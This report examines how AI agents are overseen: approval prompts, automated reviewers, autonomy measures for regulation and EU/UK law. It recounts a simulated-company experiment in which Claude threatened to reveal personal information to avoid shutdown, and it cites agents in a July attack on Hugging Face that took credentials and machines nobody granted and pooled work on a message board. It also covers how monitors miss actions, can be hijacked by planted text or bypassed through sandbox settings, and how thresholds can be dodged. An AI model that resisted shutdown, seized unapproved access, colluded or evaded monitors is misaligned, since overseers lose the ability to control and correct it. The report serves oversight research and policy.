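| A single action | Run this clean-up script | The exact command | What the command will do |
| A standing class of actions | Stop any server idle for 30 days | The wording of the rule | The cases it will cover later |

People asked to approve a single action often see very little of what matters, although this kind of approval sounds the safest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command for clearing out old files and rebuilding a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents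 damaging files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them.

The prompts that people see most often are among the least informative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products give the most information when they ask for approval of file edits and plans, while a typical request to run a command shows one line of code. Some prompts ask only whether to allow "this action".

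People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject a plan merely to get a better one. A plan also only states what the agent intends to do, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the cloud agent can't move an archive as planned and decides to delete it, approval of the plan shouldn't count as approval of the deletion.

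Standing approvals save the most time and are easy to make too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a much narrower option in Codex. When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later.

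### Agreement among agents, then a person

The Five Eyes agencies recommend requiring approval from several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well for actions with high stakes. They don't define moderate or high stakes or say how many agents must agree, and the advice appears in a list about managing third-party components. But elsewhere they say more generally that agents should never take high-impact actions without a person's prior approval.

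In the cloud account, moving one department's test servers might need two agents to agree, and deleting an archive might also need the finance director's approval. The second agent helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each agent wrongly approves 17% of bad actions, both will approve about 3% of them when their errors are independent (0.17 × 0.17), but 17% when they make the same errors.

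Two copies of one model, given the same information, will probably make many of the same errors. Agents may also agree because they follow one another. At least one agent in the attack on Hugging Face carried on because its peers were doing so. A reviewing agent should therefore run on a different model where possible, and it shouldn't benefit from finishing the task. Its agreement should never replace the person's approval, or the higher tier would be no different from the lower one.

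### What people do when an agent asks

In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is the most cited figure, and by August 2026 the company put it at 97%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The more important measure is how often users approve the dangerous ones.

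Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

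This result warrants caution, partly because Anthropic published it while making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a special environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their own company's servers. But low stakes don't easily explain why performance fell during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

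People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of those seven. They read plain descriptions instead of code, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Problems are harder to notice when they are rare, as they will be in a well-behaved agent's work.

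Some approvals of overreach in Yan's study may have been sensible. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but they were entitled to widen the task. It is harder to justify the decision of the third who let it read their recent bank transactions.

Another group in the study wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask", which put off the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan's design can't show why they were more permissive than the people who were asked to approve every action. Writing rules may have made them feel protected. The result suggests that a company should settle as many cases as it can in advance, with a firm yes or no.

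Research on older kinds of automation helps explain these results. Mitchell and colleagues review work on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. A permission request encourages both, because the agent has already decided what to do and the person only has to agree. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. For example, a finance director who hasn't looked at the cloud account for a year may not recognise a dangerous request.

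Fatigue and deadlines can also weaken sign-off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Fifty hours of review a day

The time needed for approvals grows with the number of agents. Suppose a large company runs 200 agents, each makes 30 requests a day, and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

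200 × 30 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours a day.

If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the company needs more than eight people who do nothing else. Each would see about 720 requests a day. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers refused only one dangerous command in twenty. Doubling the time for each request would require twice as many reviewers, and their attention might still lapse.

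Fewer requests would help much more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that letting agents work freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The same cut here would leave 960 requests and eight hours of review. If the company got the number down to 30 a day, one person could spend ten minutes on each, which is enough time to open the archive and see what is in it, and finish in five hours.

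Better-placed requests can replace many small ones. The cloud agent could present one list of forty idle servers, with the owner and last use of each, and ask about the three it was unsure of. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake. With a line such as "you can't undo this", the approver would know where to slow down. Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations could rotate approvers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps up their skills. Such measures would make it easier than more prompts would to meet the substance of EU law, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

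### Letting another model approve

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues treated automatic monitoring as a supplement to human review, but by 2026 it had begun to replace human review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate AI agent, instead of the user, now reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 10,000 actions produced 720 such requests, and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated review is also now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan.

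Separating the reviewer from the agent makes sense because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a set of synthetic tests.

Anthropic's figures show a trade-off between missing overeager actions and wrongly blocking ordinary ones. Its reviewer has two stages, a quick filter and a slower reasoning stage that checks anything the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For the company with 6,000 requests a day, that would mean about 24 wrongful blocks a day instead of 510. Anthropic accepted more misses to make the product usable, but a company that stands to lose more from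 a miss might choose differently.

The overeager actions in this test came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test set therefore excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

Independent tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The products' automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Stronger models didn't reliably help. One seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give detailed judgments, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

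The main cause was missing information. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that only the user's own files counted. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that put the action out of scope. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

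Those scope statements were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key. No company will write such complete ones for a real cloud account. Even so, this is the best available evidence for filling in a scope record before the job starts. A human approver who didn't know who owned the files would have had the same difficulty.

Automated review has further weaknesses that clearer instructions don't fix. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one set of results, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Those approvals are mistakes if the company wants its limits to hold even when breaking them would do little damage.

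How much the reviewer should read is also disputed. Shavit and colleagues warned that text planted to hijack an agent could also hijack its monitor, which is why Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer. But tool results may be the only place that shows who owns a job. When the scope was stated in Yang and colleagues' tests, letting reviewers see tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. A compromise would be to give the reviewer a few facts from a trusted source, such as who owns each server, while still withholding the tool results.

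Codex's reviewer also checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the company configures the sandbox to allow every command to its cloud provider, the agent can delete servers without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system offers no guarantees and won't reliably stop a model that is hiding its intentions.

### Waiting periods and actions that someone can undo

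A delay can make some approvals unnecessary. Instead of deleting an archive immediately, the cloud agent could mark it for deletion in 30 days and tell its owner. Anyone who needs the archive has a month to object, and the company pays only for an extra month of storage. The delay works well in a three-month project, but badly for urgent problems such as a folder of customer records open to the internet. This approach also treats silence as consent, so the notice has to reach someone who would recognise the archive and who isn't getting fifty similar notices a week.

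Shavit and colleagues suggest that a minimum review time, which would make the approver wait before clicking, might guard against rubber-stamping. At two minutes each, 6,000 requests a day would take 200 hours to review, so a minimum time suits only a short list of serious decisions. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them. For the cloud agent, a monthly stop would give the company three chances to notice that the work had gone off course.

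Making actions reversible lets the reviewer judge results instead of guessing from a command. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off and holds back the output.
3. An AI reviewer reads a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to send data out.
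4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

In tests on 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harmful behavior inside a tool that looked harmless, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool really was harmless.

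Caper works because everything happens inside a container that software can copy and restore. In a live cloud account, restoring a saved copy doesn't recall an email, cancel a contract or undo an hour of website downtime. The company could still rehearse some changes on a copy of its systems, but it often can't rehearse the steps that most need approval.

For those steps, a person still seems necessary. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, despite its testers' poor results. In the cloud-bill example, the table might produce a dozen such requests in three months, few enough for the finance director to ask questions and consult whoever runs the server. The company could also use the method from Anthropic's experiment to check whether the director is paying attention, occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that any careful reader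 would refuse.

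## Measuring autonomy so that a law can set a threshold

In the cloud-bill example, the company decides which steps need approval. A legislature might want to require approvals for highly autonomous agents but not for simpler ones. It would then have to define "highly autonomous" in a way that a court could apply. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers use even the word "agent" for systems that need different tests.

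Researchers and lawmakers have proposed at least four measures of autonomy: the computing power used to train the model, the number of actions an agent takes alone, readings taken inside the model, and the role left to the user.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common rule of thumb for language models is

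training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such values and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵.

This measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it requires no agreed definition of autonomy. But it doesn't measure autonomy, since the same model could answer questions in a chat window or hold the login to a company's cloud account.

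*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adds that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works. Regulators would find this compute hard to count because several people can run the same agent on a problem without knowing about one another, and one run can reuse another's stored results. An agent that keeps learning can also turn a plan it once had to work out into a single step.

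### Counting what an agent does alone

Osogami would instead cap how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. He assumes that developers can leave out actions that are dangerous in themselves, so the remaining danger comes from long, carefully chosen combinations. The cap would rise gradually:

Sequences of *T* actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk.

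A developer or deployer would file a list of permitted actions, the proposed cap, an explanation of how to count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences of actions are safe. Osogami is concerned about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Nobody can list all their warning signs in advance, but an agent can always record its own actions.

The evidence would be very hard to collect. An agent with ten kinds of action has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions, so testers could try only a tiny sample and might easily miss a rare, dangerous combination. Osogami also wants a sequence to be safe from any normal starting point, which is a demanding requirement because stopping a server can be harmless one day and interrupt payroll the next.

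The result also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting those with real effects outside the agent and perhaps ignoring its internal reasoning. Suppose the cloud agent makes 2,000 tool calls in three months, 80 of which change something, and stops for approval twelve times at even intervals. The job then has 13 stretches, each with about 154 calls and about six changes. A cap of 50 actions per stretch would forbid this arrangement if every call counted but allow it if only changes did.

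### Readings taken inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three properties of the model itself:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently it keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

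As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates some property from those numbers. Earlier researchers had used probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as the user's age and education. Boddy and Joseph would adapt the method into "agency sliders":

1. Researchers run the model through multi-step scenarios and train one probe to score a property, such as persistence, and another to find the direction *v* in the activations that changes it.
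2. The operator chooses a target score between −1 and 1.
3. As the model works, software changes its activations *h* to *h* + *αv*.
4. The software adjusts *α* until the first probe's score reaches the target.

Regulators could require tests before release and set different limits for different industries. For agents in critical infrastructure, for example, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence. They also propose agency ceilings, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system, but they don't suggest a number.

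A measure of persistence would have been useful before July, since OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent. A deceptive agent might also find probes harder to fool than behavioral tests. But Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation. They have not yet shown that a probe would detect persistence itself rather than something that accompanies it, such as task difficulty. Probing would also require access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

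### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. Their five levels might look like this for the cloud bill:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The finance director plans the cuts and asks the agent for help |
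| L2 | Collaborator | They plan together, and the director can take over any task |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads but regularly asks for advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| L5 | Observer | The director can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Under this proposal, an outside body would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it does not operate above that level, and the body would run its own tests. In one possible test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, the testers let a person approve its actions, then give it advice, and so on until it passes.

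That test partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent given easier tasks would score higher on the scale even if nobody had changed its design. Checking which steps the harness blocks until a person responds would be closer to their definition.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses a different scale, based on whether the system has authority to carry out a task, divide it up, start a new one or change how people and agents work together. This scale suits rules on self-set goals and sub-agents better, because two agents might both be L4 when only one is allowed to decide that the company's software licences need attention too.

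### Where the scores disagree

Suppose the cloud agent runs on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and asks for approval twelve times. It can be compared with a chatbot on the same model, and with an agent that works in the cloud account without asking for approval but runs on a much smaller model, with 8 billion adjustable values and the same amount of training data.

| Measure | Cloud agent | Chatbot | Small unattended agent |
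|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the EU's line | 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the line | 7.2 × 10²³, below the line |
| Tool calls in a row without a person | About 154 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Agency inside the model | Persistence probably high, but no validated score | No validated score | No validated score |
| User's role | L4 | L1 | L5 |

A threshold based on training compute puts the chatbot in the strict group and leaves out the unattended agent, even though that agent could delete every archive the company has. The action count and the user's role rank the three systems more sensibly, but neither measures what an agent can access, such as an administrator's login.

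### The proposed ban on long-term planning agents

All these measures are meant to help regulators decide how strictly to treat an agent. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that some agents are too dangerous to build at all. Cohen and Kolt wrote the article, published in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which Osogami describes as able to plan over long periods far more effectively than people. The argument has four steps:

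1. A sufficiently capable long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.
2. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency, and realistic tests may be dangerous.
3. Regulators can recognise projects that might produce such an agent by the resources they use.
4. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build these agents and strictly control the resources needed.

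The first step relies on the general argument that agents will seek resources, and shares its weakness: an agent that also aims to stay within its authority has a reason not to escape. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports another objection, common among Chinese experts, that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can set computing quotas and credit limits and shut agents down. The July attack makes this objection less convincing, because the agents took credentials and machines that nobody had given them. Those agents were trying to get a passing mark, though, and Hugging Face cut off their access within days.

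The second step rests on a dilemma described in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). Testing whether an agent would escape human control by giving it a real chance to do so risks letting it escape, but if the test offers no real chance, the agent may recognise this and behave well. Osogami adds that an agent could behave harmlessly until a chosen date after its release.

OpenAI's test in July was not safe, because it harmed an outside company, but investigators learned a great deal from it about how the agents behaved and why. A more capable agent might hide its reasons better. If so, a good test result could not show that an agent was safe, and it would be unclear when to lift a ban. Readings from inside the model might eventually show whether an agent is safe, which is a good reason to find out whether they work.

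The third step seems the weakest. Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest, and that they don't say how much is too much. A model that only makes predictions can use as much training compute as one trained to plan, and better training methods reduce the amount either needs. Regulators using this criterion could easily ban harmless models and miss a dangerous one. Osogami nonetheless finds the case for a ban compelling and offers action limits as a further safeguard.

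Even if the first three steps hold, a ban would prevent whatever good these agents could do. In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but take no actions. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a forum post about the proposal, objected that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could work like persistent goals. This is conjecture, but regulators would still need a way to check that such a system had no agency.

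The ban wouldn't cover the cloud agent. Its job lasts three months, but it doesn't plan better than a good engineer. A law that defined "long-term" only by the length of the job would ban it, along with many other harmless agents.

### How to stay under a threshold

A company could avoid a cap on actions by splitting the work among agents. If the cap is 200 tool calls and thirteen agents share the 2,000 calls equally, each makes about 154 and none has to stop. Osogami proposes joining the agents' actions into one graph and capping its total size. This works if one harness controls all the agents. He has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, as the July agents did on their message board.

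Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels have a different gap because they allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A marketing sub-agent that consults the main agent at every step could qualify for a low level with no person involved. A legal version should count only involvement by people. Splitting work among copies of one model doesn't change that model's training compute, but a developer could build a system from several models that are each below a training-compute threshold.

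An even easier way to stay under a threshold is to have someone approve requests without reading them. If an agent asks "Continue?" after every 199 calls and somebody always clicks yes, it never exceeds the cap. The same click can turn an L5 agent into an L4 one, although Feng and colleagues accept that the two carry similar risks if a simple approval lets the L4 agent do the same things. If approvers behaved like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, an agent could still carry out more than 86% of the dangerous actions it proposed. A law could count approvals only if the deployer regularly planted fake requests that looked dangerous but were harmless, and showed that its approvers refused most of them.

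New tools can raise an agent's autonomy after release without changing its training compute. If the cloud agent gains a tool for running scripts, it can stop forty servers with one call, which a simple counter would record as one action. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that added tools and supporting software can introduce dangerous capabilities.

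Under Feng and colleagues' plan, the developer would have to renew the certificate when an agent gets new tools or a new environment, with a faster procedure for minor changes. But the deployer often adds the tools, and the developer may never find out. The harness could help by blocking any tool the certificate doesn't list.

Agency sliders have a similar problem. Somebody could turn persistence down for the test and back up afterwards. The harness can also supply persistence that the model lacks. If it runs the model every hour with the instruction to keep cutting the bill, the system will be persistent even if a probe gives the model a low persistence score.

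### What regulators and standards bodies have adopted

The AI Act already uses training compute to regulate general-purpose models, though not agents specifically. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used it, but President Trump repealed the order. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy". That phrase sets no threshold, and the Act's risk classes depend mainly on what a system is for.

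China also focused on use in the guidelines on agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026. The guidelines set tiers based on "application scenarios and potential impacts", in Geopolitechs' translation. Sensitive sectors can face filing requirements, testing and recalls, while office work relies largely on self-assessment. At an ordinary company, the cloud agent would probably be in the lighter tier, however long it worked alone. The guidelines also call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those that need a user's authorisation and those an agent may make itself. Regulators can draw these boundaries without scoring any agent's autonomy.

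Some voluntary frameworks do use autonomy levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which organisations can use to classify agents they build themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. It cites the standard levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, the Berkeley framework recommends that companies buying agents require disclosure of the agents' autonomy levels.

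The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative in February 2026 to develop standards for secure agents that can work together (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that formal standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. At that pace, a standard proposed in February 2026 would appear between August 2027 and February 2029. OpenAI's agents doubled their estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months of 2026, so a fixed cap on actions could be out of date by the time it was published. A standard way of counting actions and testing approvals would last longer, and regulators could then change the cap without starting again.

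## What existing law requires of those who make and deploy agents

The companies that make and use agents have to follow existing law, but little of it mentions agents. Stevens & Bolton, a British law firm, notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 expressly addresses them. None of the main AI statutes in the EU, the UK or the US lists the aims an agent may adopt or caps the number of sub-agents it may start. The closest thing to a direct limit on acquiring resources is a handful of US state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, which in practice prevents them from owning property.

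General law limits some of the same behavior indirectly, by making a person or company answer for it:

| What the cloud agent does | Law that applies | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Uses customer records for a goal it set itself | EU and UK data protection law | The company may be in breach if the new purpose is incompatible with the one it collected the records for |
| Sends those records to another company's agent | EU and UK data protection law | The company generally needs a written contract with the other company first |
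| Signs up for more servers | Contract law | The company may have to pay |
| Logs in with a stranger's password | Laws against hacking | Prosecutors usually have to prove that a person acted knowingly or intentionally |

The law in the first row is probably the closest that general law comes to a rule on self-set goals, though it covers only personal data. The law in the last row has a serious gap. In the July attack, agents used credentials that nobody had given them or told them to use, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent.

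### When the EU treats an agent as high-risk

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act. However, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice, but not cutting cloud bills.

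Developers sell many agents for almost any kind of office work. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A developer that advertises an agent as able to do any office job would therefore struggle to argue that it wasn't meant for screening job applicants.

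This test is hard to apply to goals that an agent sets itself. Suppose the cloud agent finds that a few engineers keep leaving servers on, and starts scoring employees by how much they waste. Evaluating workers is one of the listed uses, but the developer didn't intend it and the company didn't ask for it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether authorities may go beyond a provider's stated purpose and consider how people actually use an agent, and in this example no person chose the use.

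The Act is clearer when a company deliberately changes an agent's purpose. If the company configured its cloud agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. That provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use, and many developers will presumably do so.

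None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A school that starts using an agent to mark exams this month has almost a year before the duties take effect.

### What the duty of human oversight demands

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

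For most high-risk uses, the Act lets the provider and deployer choose how people will oversee the system and does not require sign-off. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Gardhouse and colleagues find this approach ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. Suppose an agent screens 2,000 job applications overnight and sends 1,900 rejections before anyone arrives at work. The recruiter had a stop button but wasn't there to use it. A regulator could reasonably argue that this oversight wasn't "effective" and that the agent should have held its emails until morning. On that reading, Article 14 would require approval at some points, though it doesn't list them. Companies can't be sure of this until regulators or courts confirm it.

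### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

The Act's separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models already apply. A developer that follows a voluntary code of practice is presumed to meet the duties the code covers. Other developers must show compliance some other way.

The code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions power-seeking and self-replication as possible sources. No other EU rule comes as close to addressing the argument that agents will seek resources whatever their goals.

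What the code requires is a process:

1. The developer tests what the model can do, including as part of an agent with tools. The tests must be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities.
2. It works out how harm could occur and how bad it could be, using incident reports and outside evaluators as well as its own tests.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors and for later improvements in the model.
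4. If the risk is unacceptable, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The developer must also consider whether its model might collude with other AI systems. In July, for example, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart pooled their work on a message board.

The main weakness is the third step, in which the developer judges whether its own risk is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this kind of discretion, together with the industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on agents. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an event like the July attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release.

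### Why rules for finished products fit agents badly

The AI Act takes its structure from product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product, declares that it meets the rules and sells it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works only if regulators can tell where the system begins and ends, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. The cloud agent can make all three conditions harder to meet within a day by starting twelve sub-agents, gaining a tool for running scripts and asking another company's agent for a forecast.

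Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to stay that way. Testers can measure the accuracy of an image-recognition system by comparing its answers with the right ones. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so testers have no set of right answers to compare its decisions with.

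A very capable agent can also behave badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. When Claude learned from emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, it reasoned that it couldn't pursue the goal offline and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Claude understood its goal, so a test of accuracy would have missed the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to the right standard but isn't easy to achieve in practice.

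Responsibility is also hard to divide. The developer knows the model best and the deployer knows what the agent is connected to, so each needs information from the other. Neither can foresee every combination of tools and tasks. Enforcement is split too, because national authorities supervise many AI systems while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An agent is both, so regulators could disagree about which of them should investigate a harmful purchase. Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulators who check only from time to time lack the tools to step in while an agent is acting.

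### UK regulators hold the deployer responsible

The UK has chosen to apply existing law through its existing regulators. Four of them, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026, they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Their letter to ministers of 16 November sets out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

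UK regulators hold a deployer responsible however autonomous its agent is. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that an earlier DRCF paper makes clear that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to the same effect. The ICO reasons that organisations can still control what an agent is authorised to do and what information it can reach. This is a sensible basis for responsibility, but it is weaker when the agent gets around those controls.

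On 8 October, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. The enquiries followed reports of agents bypassing protections and reaching outside systems. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that these are only enquiries and that the ICO hasn't found anyone in breach. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. A code would give deployers firmer answers than general statements about responsibility.

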